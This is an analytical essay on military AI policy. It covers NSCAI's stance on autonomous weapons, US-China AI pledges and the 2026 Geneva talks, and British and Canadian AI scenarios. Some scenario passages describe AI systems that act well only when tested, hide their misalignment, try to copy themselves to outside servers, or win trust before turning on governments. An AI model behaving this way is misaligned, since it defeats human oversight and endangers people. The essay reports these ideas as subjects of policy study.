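1. Armed forces can use them lawfully if the weapons are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use.
2. The Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that American weapons are safe and reliable and that commanders use them lawfully.
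3. There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The United States should not support a global ban.

NSCAI thought the first judgment allowed a weapon to carry out the remaining steps of an attack by itself once a person had authorised the attack on a target or group of targets. How often the weapon should seek further approval would depend on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time in a city might need frequent approval, while one under the sea, where conditions change less and there are fewer people, might need little. NSCAI opposed requiring human approval for every step because commanders might respond by using unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

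The commissioners also thought AI could save lives by recognising targets better. They cited a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that mistaken identification of targets caused about half of the incidents where US forces harmed civilians. That is a good argument for software that helps soldiers identify targets, but a weaker one for removing the need for a soldier's approval, since a soldier could use the same software and still make the decision.

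The second judgment rests largely on a 2012 Pentagon directive. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces receive it. For the third judgment, the commissioners cited Russian ground robots that performed poorly in Syria and the Blowfish A3, a Chinese drone whose maker advertises that it can carry out autonomous lethal strikes. They also noted that Russia and China keep their review procedures secret, "if they exist at all". Because of this secrecy, "little evidence" is a weak basis for concluding that the procedures are bad. But the secrecy is itself a problem, because a country that can't see how its rival tests weapons has to plan for careless testing.

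### Whether to ban autonomous weapons

The commissioners gave several reasons for rejecting a ban on autonomous weapons. States had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, since inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice and no state would want to reveal it. A ban would put pressure on countries that obey international law, while Russia and China would break the ban. If some American allies joined and the United States did not, their forces might also find it harder to fight together.

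Defining autonomous weapons is probably the least serious problem. The Pentagon's own directive defines them well enough for its officials to apply special rules to them. States have not agreed on a definition, but negotiation is supposed to produce that agreement.

Verification is much harder because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can be a few lines of software, which its owner could change after the inspectors leave. The commissioners recognised that verification might improve, and left room for rules on specific technologies once states could check compliance.

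The three groups wanted the president to issue an executive order on autonomous weapons, and the State Department to study how international rules, including a possible ban, would affect relations between states. They had not asked for an immediate ban. The commission instead endorsed the existing US policy of opposing a ban. Klare, who read the January draft of the report, contrasted the commission's confidence in "properly designed and tested" weapons with warnings from human rights and arms control groups that no one can trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war.

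These positions are partly about different weapons. The commission describes a system that has passed American tests and has a human commander, while the critics worry about whatever systems armies send into battle. The commissioners also expected Russian and Chinese weapons to be unsafe, so they disagree with the critics mainly about whether a treaty would reduce the danger.

### The five recommendations

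1. Declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
2. Discuss how AI affects crisis stability in the existing strategic talks with Russia, and start similar talks with China.
3. Work with allies on international standards for developing, testing and using AI weapons.
4. Develop ways to verify future arms control agreements. A weapon might, for instance, produce tamper-proof records of what it did, which inspectors could check if they suspected a violation.
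5. Fund research on keeping these weapons out of the wrong hands, with features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming them.

The talks in the second recommendation could lead to an agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, on how autonomous vehicles should behave near each other. Such an agreement might have prevented the collision between the patrol boats in the strait. The countries could also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would block certain kinds of escalation until a human approved them.

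Some of this came from critics. Klare reports that arms control experts met representatives of the commission in November 2020 and argued for human control of nuclear decisions, for tripwires, and for talks with Russia and China. The commission adopted all three in some form, so the experts had considerable influence on its response to escalation, but they failed to change its position on a ban.

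The fifth recommendation includes the possibility of sharing safety technology with rivals. The United States did this in the 1970s, when it gave the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. The commissioners weren't sure that AI had an equivalent, because a feature that makes a weapon more reliable may also make it better at fighting.

### A pledge that nobody can check

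The first recommendation seems inconsistent with the fourth judgment. The commissioners rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance, but they recommended a nuclear pledge that they admitted was also unverifiable. They argued that the pledge could still help because it addressed "a classic prisoner's dilemma".

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they both cooperated than if neither did. The table shows Norland's payoffs from automating its nuclear launch decisions or leaving them to humans. Sudland faces the same choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

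| | Sudland keeps humans in charge | Sudland automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norland keeps humans in charge | 3 | 0 |
| Norland automates | 4 | 1 |

Norland gains one point by automating, whatever Sudland does, so a promise from Sudland should make no difference to Norland's decision.

Fortunately for its case, the commission's explanation fits a different game, which game theorists call an assurance game. NSCAI wrote that countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others weren't building them. If so, Norland prefers to keep humans in charge as long as Sudland does, and the 4 in the table should be lower, perhaps a 2. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, since an automated system might start a war over a false alarm, and Norland would suffer in that war too.

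Let *q* be the probability Norland assigns to Sudland keeping humans in charge. Keeping humans in charge is then worth 3*q* to Norland on average, and automating is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, so keeping humans in charge is better when *q* is above one half. A pledge that raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 gives Norland a reason to keep humans in charge, even without any inspection. With the original value of 4 in place of 2, automating would be worth 3*q* + 1, which is always more than 3*q*.

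The pledge helps only if Norland finds it somewhat believable. A government that was secretly automating would also willingly sign, so a refusal might be more informative than a signature. The commissioners wanted the United States to lead an international pressure campaign if Russia or China refused. They had some reason to expect a refusal, because public reports indicated that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to commit. They also acknowledged that leaders might automate because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, which a rival's promise would not change.

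The table also suggests why the commissioners could support this pledge and oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. A drone that doesn't wait for approval may win a battle, so a country could gain by cheating even if its rival is honest, and the 4 in the table doesn't change. But this won't be true of every weapon. An autonomous system that can attack a rival's missile-warning satellites might be so likely to cause a nuclear alarm that both sides would rather do without it.

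Some risk would remain even if everyone kept such a pledge. The commissioners wanted AI to help with early warning and to compare readings from several sensors, which could catch false alarms. But AI could also cause false alarms, as it did in "Orbits".

### What became of the pledge and the talks

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. China followed two years later, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had said so together. Their joint commitment is one sentence long, does not explain how either government will carry it out, and does not include Russia.

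A broader understanding may have followed in November 2026, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

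Bessent's wording covers more than nuclear weapons but requires less human control. A commander who approves an attack on a group of targets and leaves the rest to the machine counts as "involved", so both countries could probably keep every weapon the commission wanted to allow. The word "major" is also a weakness, because escalation often begins with something small. For example, nobody on the frigate would have called it a major operation when the Sudland captain jammed Norland's satellite.

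The regular talks with China that the commission hoped for have come closer. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official statements. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue. The statements are otherwise nearly identical, and both give November as the date of the next exchange.

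The commissioners wanted military, diplomatic and security officials to discuss crisis stability, but this dialogue covers the much wider subject of AI's "risks and benefits". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, which is closer to what the commission wanted. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel. For example, if Norland's software fires at a weather balloon, its officers need to know whether to call Sudland before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

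### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

The dispute over a ban was partly settled on 21 November 2026. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed in Geneva to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The conference president, Julien Thoni, expected the work to establish which weapons international law forbids and which it only regulates, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The agreement is compatible with the commission's position, which left room for rules on specific types of weapon.

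Most of the countries wanted a legally binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of them halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then became weaker. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the proposal was to negotiate an "instrument" with no settled legal force, though still "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, those words had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

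The commissioners had predicted that Russian and Chinese promises would be empty. Russia's behaviour in Geneva fits this only partly, because a government that expected to sign a treaty and ignore it would have had little reason to argue over a verb in the middle of the night. Perhaps Moscow thought that binding rules would hurt it, through pressure from other countries or limits on what it could openly buy and sell. There are also more mundane explanations. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said there were no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

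The countries must also agree on the result by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block binding rules again. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that wrote to the commission in 2020, called the outcome "an empty agreement". Løvold thinks states that want a ban will now have to pursue it outside the convention. They could finish a treaty sooner that way, but probably without the countries whose weapons worry them most.

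## The UK Government Office for Science's AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science has described ten futures, in two sets of five, whereas NSCAI described one. In the worst case in the first set, a company owns the most advanced AI system, and governments take too long to agree on how to make it safe. In the worst case in the second set, a partnership of the US government and American companies owns the most advanced system, and the great powers are in an arms race.

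The Government Office for Science did the research for its first set of scenarios in 2023 and had experts review it quickly, so that it would be ready for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. It published a summary in October 2023, in a paper now online as *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025). The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), has January 2024 on its cover, but the Office did not publish it until April 2025. The revised set followed in June 2026, in a report whose contents page wrongly dates the earlier one to April 2024.

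The team therefore wrote the first set of scenarios well before its publication, when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models. Each scenario lists turning points in 2025, but almost a third of that year had passed before the public could read about them.

### From 32 futures to five

The 2023 team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties, such as the supply of computing power and the level of global conflict, into five critical ones. For each of the five, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

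- Capability: AI improves gradually under human oversight, or it acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals.
- Ownership, access and constraints: a few big companies control the best systems, or start-ups and open source developers have them too.
- Safety: safety measures keep up with AI, or they fall behind.
- Level and distribution of use: AI becomes part of most people's daily lives, or it doesn't.
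- Geopolitical context: countries share resources and align their rules, with less conflict and fewer broken supply chains, or they do the opposite.

AI capability clearly belonged among the scenarios' uncertainties, because the experts consulted by the Government Office for Science disagreed widely about it. They gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first AI with roughly human-level general abilities, and some said it would never arrive.

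Two extremes on each of five axes give 32 possible futures. The team checked all 40 pairs of extremes from different axes and ruled out futures containing pairs that made no sense together. If high capability and high cooperation can't coexist, for instance, eight futures disappear, because the other three axes can combine in eight ways. Thirteen futures remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, not the five they thought most likely. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to the project as a whole.

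The Government Office for Science then scored each scenario from 1 to 5.

| 2023 scenario | Global cooperation | Capability | Safety | Access | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI Wild West | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

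Cooperation never rises above 3, and it reaches 3 only where AI is disappointing. Experts at the workshops had already judged that high capability fits best with low cooperation, because very capable AI could set off an arms race. The scenarios illustrate that judgement, so they aren't evidence for it. The Office had also decided to leave out any largely benign future, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action.

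The geopolitical axis is also flawed because it treats cooperation and conflict as opposites, when rivals can cooperate on one danger while fighting over something else. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American forces. Planners would benefit from considering a future in which Washington and Beijing agree on rules for military AI during a crisis over Taiwan, but such a future has no natural place on this axis.

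### Geopolitics in the first set

Each 2023 scenario discusses geopolitics briefly, usually in one paragraph. AI Disappoints describes the calmest international situation. In it, AI progress is slow and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing. By the late 2020s governments are more willing to work together, partly because the effects of climate change are getting worse and partly because some harms from AI have become serious enough to act on. The Office thinks a slowdown could make it easier to agree on rules but could also lead governments to neglect the subject.

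In AI Disrupts the Workforce, countries race their adversaries to develop AI. Western countries begin to make more of their own advanced chips, so the blocs depend on each other less, which the Office expects to increase the risk of conflict. It presumably reasons that a war would hurt every country's chip supply while they all buy from the same few factories. At the time, Taiwan made 92 percent of the most advanced chips. But relying on the same factories also gives countries a reason to fight for control of them, and the Office doesn't weigh this against the peaceful effect of trade.

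In Unpredictable Advanced AI, conflict is both a cause and a result of a breakthrough in AI. A conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025, and only the big companies can afford what is left, so open source developers look for ways to build AI with less computing power. In the late 2020s they succeed by combining several narrow systems into highly capable agents that anyone can use. Hostile groups have followed the work closely and use the new tools as soon as they appear. The new cyber and military capabilities lead to a series of incidents and to "emerging conflicts between blocks of countries". The Office doesn't describe any of the incidents, so it is hard to judge how close the blocs come to a large war.

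#### AI Wild West

The AI in this scenario is only moderately capable. The problems come from the number of systems and the variety of people who use them. Big companies, start-ups and open source developers in many countries compete, and the police struggle with the volume of fraud and other crime.

Authoritarian states, which the Office does not name, do well in this scenario. They use AI widely at home for public services and surveillance, and the data they collect helps them make breakthroughs. Their products go on sale abroad from 2025. These are cheap and very good at certain tasks, so some British people and businesses buy them, although large companies and the public sector avoid them. By 2030 the products have become a means of espionage and political interference. Criminals and hostile states also clone voices and faces, and foreign countries steal trade secrets on a large scale.

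All of this is grey-zone activity, and much of it is difficult to prove. For example, a port in Sudland might buy scheduling software from a company in Norland. Sudland's investigators then find that the software has been sending the movements of naval supply ships to a server in Norland. The company says it collects data from every customer to improve the product, and Norland's government denies any knowledge of it. Both may be telling the truth. Sudland can ban the software, but a stronger response would look foolish, and there may be fifty more companies like this one.

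According to the Office, governments find it hard to hold anyone to account across borders. Democracies might agree on rules among themselves but would still disagree fundamentally with other blocs about what AI is for. The Office asks how countries could reach a global agreement when their AI systems are built with different values.

The scenario does not describe how this constant friction could lead to war. Its advice for policymakers covers law enforcement, online content and protecting public services from attack, so it is more useful to a police force than to a defence ministry. A defence planner would have to add the missing step, such as a cloned voice giving a false order during a real crisis.

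#### Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge

Shortly before 2030, a big technology company launches a system it calls artificial general intelligence, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for weeks, sets its own intermediate goals and may be able to improve itself. It passes every agreed safety test, which helps explain the safety score of 4. But the testers can't tell whether it is safe or only behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Other companies are close behind, and hackers are trying to break in.

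The geopolitical passage is mild, with no threats and no mention of armed forces. In it, governments and companies have spent the decade promising to develop safe AI together and have made some progress. But they can't agree on what to do about the new generation of systems, partly because people already use AI for so much. Some also think the power of the big technology companies stands in the way of global regulation. The countries where the leading companies are based gain a strategic economic advantage.

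Governments seem unlikely to treat such a system as purely a matter of regulation. The timing may partly explain the optimism. At the summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration recognising the need to manage AI's risks together. The Office also wrote each scenario around its most notable problem, which in this one is a loss of control over the AI.

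The passage shows that cooperation can fail without hostility. An agreement negotiated in good faith comes too late if it takes five years and the system spreads through the economy in one. Some of the experts thought such a catastrophe was implausible by 2030, while others considered it plausible enough to plan for.

### The revision of June 2026

The Government Office for Science rewrote the scenarios because both AI and world politics had changed. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a system in January 2025 trained at a fraction of the cost of Western ones, and the American government's shift in policy focus from safety to growth and global leadership.

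The Office kept the critical uncertainties but made job losses a separate one, bringing the total to six, and renamed the geopolitical uncertainty "global cooperation". Two extremes for each uncertainty would give 64 possible futures, but the Office instead reworked four of its old scenarios and added a fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture.

The scenarios now follow three paths for AI capability.

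1. Progress slows, and in 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks (Slow Burn and Open Frontier).
2. Progress continues, and AI matches most people at most mental tasks (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy).
3. Progress takes off, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks (Take-Off).

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
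| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The ends of each scale mark the limits of what the Office considers plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI that is substantially better than in 2026. Even a 5 for global cooperation, where countries agree on shared standards for governing AI and supply chains are fairly stable, includes continued strategic competition and militarisation of AI. In 2023, the top of this scale meant less conflict.

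The first two paths each contain two scenarios with about equally capable AI, so something else must explain why one scenario is more peaceful than the other.

### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

In Slow Burn, which scores 3 for cooperation, states launch frequent cyberattacks with the help of AI. AI is also central to military operations, including drone warfare, though humans remain in the loop for most uses. The United States keeps a narrow lead that may be shrinking, and governments use trade controls to keep important technology from each other. AI is also good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software, and the Office credits the resulting strong cyber defences with preventing serious escalation.

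In Open Frontier, the cooperation score is 2, and most of the world belongs to an American or a Chinese sphere of influence. Cyberattack generally outpaces defence. Attacks disrupt critical infrastructure, cyberwarfare between states drives escalation, and AI-generated content has caused several international incidents. Humans also remain in the loop in this scenario, but selecting a target can take seconds instead of hours, so they may give little thought to approving it.

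The contrast suggests that cyber defence could matter more for peace than a slowdown in AI, since AI has slowed in both worlds. But this only compares two stories, which also differ in other ways. In Open Frontier, for example, open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, are much closer to the best systems, so more people have powerful tools.

Open Frontier also differs from most accounts of AI and war, which treat war only as a possible result of AI. In this scenario, war helps determine the state of AI in 2030. AI progress slows after 2028 because a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains, not because researchers run out of ideas. Conflict in East Asia and export controls keep computing power scarce. The Office doesn't identify the countries that are fighting or explain how the conflict began. Its evidence annex says that Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced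 chips, which suggests how the conflict could restrict their supply.

The two could also reinforce each other. Scarce computing power pushes businesses towards cheaper open-weight systems. These are harder to monitor, and users can easily remove their safeguards, so attacks become more common. Attacks by states then drive further escalation. The Office describes each of these steps in a different part of the scenario but doesn't connect them.

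In the 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, a chip shortage had the opposite effect and pushed developers into a breakthrough. A shortage could plausibly slow AI or make it more efficient, probably depending on how severe it is and how long it lasts. A government hoping to hold back a rival by cutting off its chips should consider both possibilities.

### Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy

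Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation, the only high score in either set. In this scenario, dangerous accidents and misuse earlier in the decade frightened governments into working together. Allies, including the European Union and the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), share safety standards for the most capable systems. International red lines require a human in the loop for most military uses.

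Even so, compliance is partial and hard to verify, and countries increasingly suspect that some are evading the rules. The passage doesn't mention China. The scenario rated highest for global cooperation is therefore one in which the firmest agreement is among allies who were unlikely to fight each other anyway. NSCAI raised the same verification problem as an objection to a ban on autonomous weapons, and it remains in this scenario despite good intentions.

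Transformation Economy has the same level of capability but scores 1, which the Office defines as rivalry over powerful and militarised AI driving international fragmentation and conflict. The passage describes nothing like this, and no country in it is close to war, although Britain's independence suffers. Two American companies control nearly the whole market, and countries such as Britain depend on them for productivity and defence. Access to the best systems sometimes depends on a country's political alignment, and trade deficits weaken Britain's negotiating position.

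It makes more sense to treat the score as a measure of how badly countries cooperate and to look for conflict in the text. Judged by its score alone, this world would seem as dangerous as Take-Off, which also has a 1. In the scenario, countries adopt AI at different speeds, which causes large and sudden shifts in their relative economic power, and the faster ones also pull ahead militarily. Such shifts can give the declining side a motive for preventive war, but the Office doesn't discuss that.

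### Take-Off, step by step

Take-Off is the only scenario on the fastest path. The Government Office for Science organises it by topic, but its account of the danger can be arranged chronologically.

1. AI systems take over AI research. Each generation helps to build a better one, and the leading systems have their largest advantages over people in software, cybersecurity and AI research itself.
2. The United States gets ahead. Its partnership with the leading companies directs millions of AI workers, which extend its lead and make the most important military procurement decisions. China has fully nationalised its AI industry and is close behind.
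3. The race pushes safety aside. The people in charge dismiss warnings about the leading system, which is misaligned and hides it well, and they give it control of critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but every incident looks isolated and every repair seems to work.
4. Fear spreads. Since even a small lead might be enough to disable a rival's defences, states form blocs and take greater risks. America's adversaries also develop swarms of drones that can fight without human intervention.
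5. Machines speed up the confrontation. Cyber operations run automatically, AI shortens the time for decisions, and nobody can be sure who is behind an attack. All of this makes a miscalculation more likely.

These steps don't all depend on each other. If the leading system were perfectly obedient, the third step would do less harm, but the rivals would still fear each other and have little time to think. The chain depends more on the fourth step, because without the fear of a disabling attack the race would look more like ordinary economic competition. For the chain to work, governments only have to believe that a small lead is enough, whether or not it is.

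The fifth step can be made more precise with the example of Norland and Sudland. Suppose all of Norland's radars go dark. An ordinary fault causes this on one day in 1,000. Norland's officers also think that, on any given day, there is one chance in 10,000 that Sudland will start an attack, which would begin with the radars. Once the radars are dark, the probability of an attack is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001) = 0.09.

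In the original example, Norland waits because the probability of a Sudland strike is below 0.4, the level above which Norland does better to strike first. Suppose instead that years of reckless behaviour have persuaded the officers that the daily chance of an attack is one in 1,000. The same calculation then gives 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001), or 0.5, so Norland does better to strike. The radars fail in the same way in both cases, and the decision changes only because the officers already believed something different about Sudland.

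Waiting would help, because an engineer might find the fault within an hour, and the probability of an attack would then fall to almost nothing. But if Norland has automated its response, or expects Sudland to complete an attack within minutes, it may not wait. Fear, uncertain attribution and speed are therefore more dangerous together than any of them is alone.

Looking ahead to 2040, the Office also warns that competition over critical technology supply chains could grow into a wider conflict. It says a disruption in an important region could slow progress and narrow the leaders' advantage. That would give the country in second place a reason to want the disruption, though the Office doesn't draw this conclusion. The conflict in the Open Frontier scenario shows the possible effect on AI.

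### What the revision changed

Take-Off is mainly a new version of Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. Its score for safety, which the Office now calls security, fell from 4 to 1, and its score for global cooperation fell from 2 to 1.

The Government Office for Science explains in its annex on the changes that it lowered the safety score to match the scenario's main themes and because it had merged in Unpredictable Advanced AI, which already scored 1. It lowered the cooperation score because the AI race had become a key theme. In explaining these changes, the office does not claim that events had made the danger greater, so the lower scores don't by themselves show that the British government became much more pessimistic about AI between 2023 and 2026.

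The merger also changed the source of the danger. The unsafe systems in Unpredictable Advanced AI were open source and anyone could misuse them, which calls for controls on what developers release. In Take-Off, the most dangerous system belongs to the leading power and runs parts of its critical infrastructure, so reducing the danger requires a government to restrain itself during a race.

In 2023 the Government Office for Science supplemented its scenarios with "wildcards", events it considered possible but not likely by 2030. In one, an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it surpasses all humans at every mental task. In another, economic competition between states becomes so strong that they disregard safety and concentrate on capability. By 2026, both ideas had moved into the main set in a slightly milder form, as the first and third steps of the Take-Off scenario. The Office does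 not assign probabilities to its scenarios, but it evidently thought these developments now deserved more attention from planners.

The Office's description of the world also became more pessimistic. In 2023 it wrote that most current conflicts were within countries and that war deaths had declined since the Second World War. It even noted a positive effect of the war in Ukraine, which had brought the West and its allies closer together. In 2026 it wrote that global tensions were at their highest since the aftermath of the Second World War, a surprising claim given the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Office supports this claim partly with the Global Peace Index, which has fallen almost every year since 2014. The index is good evidence that the world has become more violent, but overall violence is a poor measure of tension between nuclear powers.

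The revised set is gloomier in some ways, but it also includes a more cooperative future. Cooperation scores ranged from 1 to 3 in 2023 and now range from 1 to 5 because of Augmented Growth. That scenario combines AI at about the human level with strong cooperation, whereas the earlier set paired capable AI with poor cooperation. Take-Off, the scenario with the fastest AI progress, still has no peaceful counterpart. Planners therefore can't use the set to explore cooperation during an AI take-off, which may be when cooperation would matter most.

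The Office encourages departments to write their own versions of the scenarios, which could fill such gaps. For its version, the Department of Health and Social Care extended Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The same method would suit the Ministry of Defence, which took part in the workshops for the 2026 scenarios. It could begin with Take-Off and add the incident that starts the war.

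## Defence ministries, allied governments and annual threat assessments

At a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, some participants described a kind of event that Take-Off leaves out. They imagined that if one country alone controlled a superintelligence (AI far better than people at most or all mental tasks), a rival might attack that country, possibly with nuclear weapons, before the gap between them became too wide.

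The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted the workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), along with an anonymous summary of the discussion, which they warn may not reflect the views of every participant or organisation. Their account shows what some officials and experts find plausible but doesn't state Canadian policy.

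### The Canadian scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios from three critical uncertainties: how far AI advances by 2030 (five possible paths), whether people can control it, and whether the frontier has many developers, a few or one. These combine into 30 possible futures. They mostly chose extreme ones because they thought governments neglected these. They consider superintelligence that obeys its owners very unlikely by 2030, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

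| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who has the best AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stall | Barely more capable than in the mid-2020s, but more reliable | Many companies in many countries |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many mental tasks, and perhaps one breakthrough away from matching them at all | Many companies in many countries |
| Hypercompetition, company version | Controllable superintelligence | Two American companies, two Chinese and one from elsewhere |
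| Hypercompetition, state version | Controllable superintelligence | The US and Chinese governments |
| Hyperpower | Controllable superintelligence | One owner, which the workshop imagined first as American and then as Chinese |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Nobody |

In AI Stall, military AI gives the leading powers a greater advantage over everyone else but hardly changes the balance between them. Participants worried more about crime, foreign interference and unrest over lost jobs.

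Precarious Precipice describes a more direct route to war between major powers. One country might suddenly become able to find the mobile missiles its rival relies on for retaliation, or to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. Either ability could undermine deterrence. Participants also thought countries might fight over the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. In this scenario, a country that adopts AI slowly falls behind, but one that adopts it quickly may hand important decisions to systems that fail in unexpected ways.

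In the company version of Hypercompetition, the five firms attack each other's computers and might eventually use the armed forces of governments they control. Some participants expected that once governments understood what the technology could do, they would take over such companies, which would lead to something like the state version.

In the state version, neither the United States nor China can be confident of winning a war. The situation might even become stable, especially if both superintelligent systems correctly advise their governments that peace is in their interest. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the early part of the race is more dangerous, because the two sides may misjudge who is ahead. If Norland believes it is a year behind Sudland, while Sudland believes they are level, Norland might attack to avoid a defeat that Sudland isn't planning. Sudland would have little reason to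 expect the attack.

#### One owner

The group that discussed an American superintelligence spent much of its time on war, and several members called nuclear confrontation the "first and main risk". An adversary might strike to limit American dominance, or the United States might use its new advantage to eliminate its enemies. The group thought what governments believed about the system would matter more than what it could do. A company might begin disabling its competitors before announcing or even finishing its system, so rivals would have reason to distrust official denials.

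The group also imagined the owner signing an agreement, pretending to destroy the system and continuing in secret. This is a much worse form of the verification problem that NSCAI raised about autonomous weapons. A rival that can't tell whether the system still exists may feel no safer after the agreement.

The group that discussed a Chinese superintelligence found no benefits, and some members called it the worst thing that could happen. They listed risks including a third world war and the "annihilation of Taiwan". They were less worried about an American system because the United States was Canada's ally. But if a country without superintelligence has a motive to attack the one that has it, the United States would have that motive in the Chinese scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't report who the group thought would start the world war. The group mainly recommended diplomacy, such as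 pressing China to agree to safe terms of use.

#### Rogue ASI and the closing discussion

Most of the discussion of Rogue ASI concerned human extinction and desperate countermeasures, such as destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses. The written scenario also contains a possible link to war between countries, because the system might win people's trust by giving one power new weapons or good strategic advice before it can act without human help. A government could believe it was winning an ordinary arms race while the system advising it was preparing to get rid of that government.

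In the closing discussion, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. This partly reflects the organisers' choice of scenarios, since the two with many developers also have much weaker AI. A fairer comparison would be between the scenarios in which five companies, two governments or one owner have controllable superintelligence. The workshop gives some reason to think one owner is worse than two, but different groups discussed these cases and nobody scored them on a common scale.

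The organisers did not estimate how likely the scenarios were. They argue that governments should prepare even if the chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years is only 5 percent, because so much would be at stake. This is a strong argument for emergency plans, which are cheap. They also recommend preventing anyone in the world from developing such systems until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The argument is weaker here, and the probability matters more, because such a ban would be very costly if the danger turned out to be small.

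To reduce the danger of war, they recommend arms control between the leading AI powers and limits on AI in important military decisions. They also suggest that rivals agree on "scaled and predictable" sabotage and retaliation, so that an attack on a data centre, for example, would not come as a complete surprise. They cite a proposal for deterrence through sabotage co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former chair of NSCAI. One participant warned that mutual assured destruction is "just mutual destruction" without talks to create assurance.

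### The American threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 annual threat assessment, the American intelligence agencies discussed AI mostly as part of the threat from China. In 2026 they gave it its own section and also expressed concern about whether people will stay in control of it. Their discussion of AI does not mention superintelligence. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that AI is far more prominent than in the two previous editions, but that the agencies no longer give much attention to AI-made disinformation.

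The table compares what the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote in March 2025 with what the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote a year later.

| Subject | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's aim in AI | China "almost certainly" has a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 | China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030 |
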